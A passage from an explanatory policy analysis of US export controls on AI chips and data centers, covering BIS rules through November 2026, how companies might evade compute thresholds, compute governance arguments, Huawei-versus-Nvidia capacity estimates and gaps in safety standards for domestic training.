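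BIS has partly adapted to this by counting linked data centers together in the November 2026 rule, as Katten notes. A Chinese company could still try to rent just under the limit from many unrelated operators. To perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, it would need about 32,000 H100s, or 700 from each of 46 operators, and a training method that tolerated slow links among them. This would be very awkward for now, but it would get easier if methods like DiLoCo worked at large scale or newer models needed fewer operations.

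Spreading a training run across several sites doesn't necessarily make it hard to find. A developer with three 400-megawatt campuses still needs substations, cooling equipment and well over 100,000 chips at each. Regulators would have to inspect all three and understand how they work together, which is harder than inspecting one site but much easier than searching for thousands of small computers.

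### What can rules about data centers achieve?

Some researchers see control over chips as a way to set safety and security conditions for AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that chips suit this purpose because regulators can detect them, count them and deny access to them, and because only a small number of companies make them. BIS applied this reasoning in October 2024, when it offered data centers easier access to chips in return for security plans and inspections. ChinaTalk argues for the narrower condition that cloud companies identify their customers, because otherwise the US government can't know how China uses rented computing power.

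The mechanism is sound as long as the operator needs American chips and BIS checks how the operator uses them. But the published conditions covered guards, networks, customers and chip counts, and none would have required a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. BIS might have been able to add such a condition for foreign sites, though its officials have more experience judging who should receive a machine than whether an AI model is safe.

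Others argue that strict rules drive buyers to other suppliers. In May 2025, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang called the controls on China a failure and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He had a financial interest in that view, but Beijing's support for domestic chips is consistent with it. Enrico Chinello, an analyst at the Swiss bank Julius Baer, told The Straits Times that the AI market could be splitting into an American-aligned part and a Chinese one, each with its own chips, models and infrastructure.

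How far buyers can switch depends on what Chinese companies can make, and at present that isn't much. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get about 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte of it:

11 × 9 = 99

Huawei would then produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of that memory, it would reach only about 11 percent. A few favored customers abroad could get Huawei chips, but a region the size of Southeast Asia could not replace Nvidia with them. The argument may become much stronger in the 2030s, when governments that resent the rules now may still remember them.

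A different objection is that site rules mainly govern who owns the chips, not how people use them. Gary Wojtaszek, a director at the data center company GDS, told Asia Times that the controls restricted shipments of chips but not the movement of AI data or trained models. This fairly described what happened in Johor until November 2026. A non-Chinese company owned the data center, and a Chinese company trained the model there and could send the finished weights to China over the internet.

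BIS has since answered part of the objection, because a data center may now need a license when its customers change, even if its chips don't move. But the test still depends mostly on who the customer is. Above the 12 million TPP threshold, a supplier or data center needs a license before a Chinese company can use its chips to train a harmless translation model, while a Brazilian company can use the same chips to train a far more capable model for itself without triggering that requirement. The same rule removed the export control on model weights, as Holland & Knight notes, so BIS now has less control over where a trained model goes.

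Analysts doubt that large American cloud companies would risk renting to Chinese companies at home, which the new rule still allows, according to The Straits Times. The rules described so far set conditions on exports, reexports and transfers abroad, or on what Americans do for foreign projects, but none sets a safety standard for what a laboratory in the United States trains for itself. For example, SpaceXAI doesn't need an export license to train a model on Colossus 2, however dangerous the model might be.
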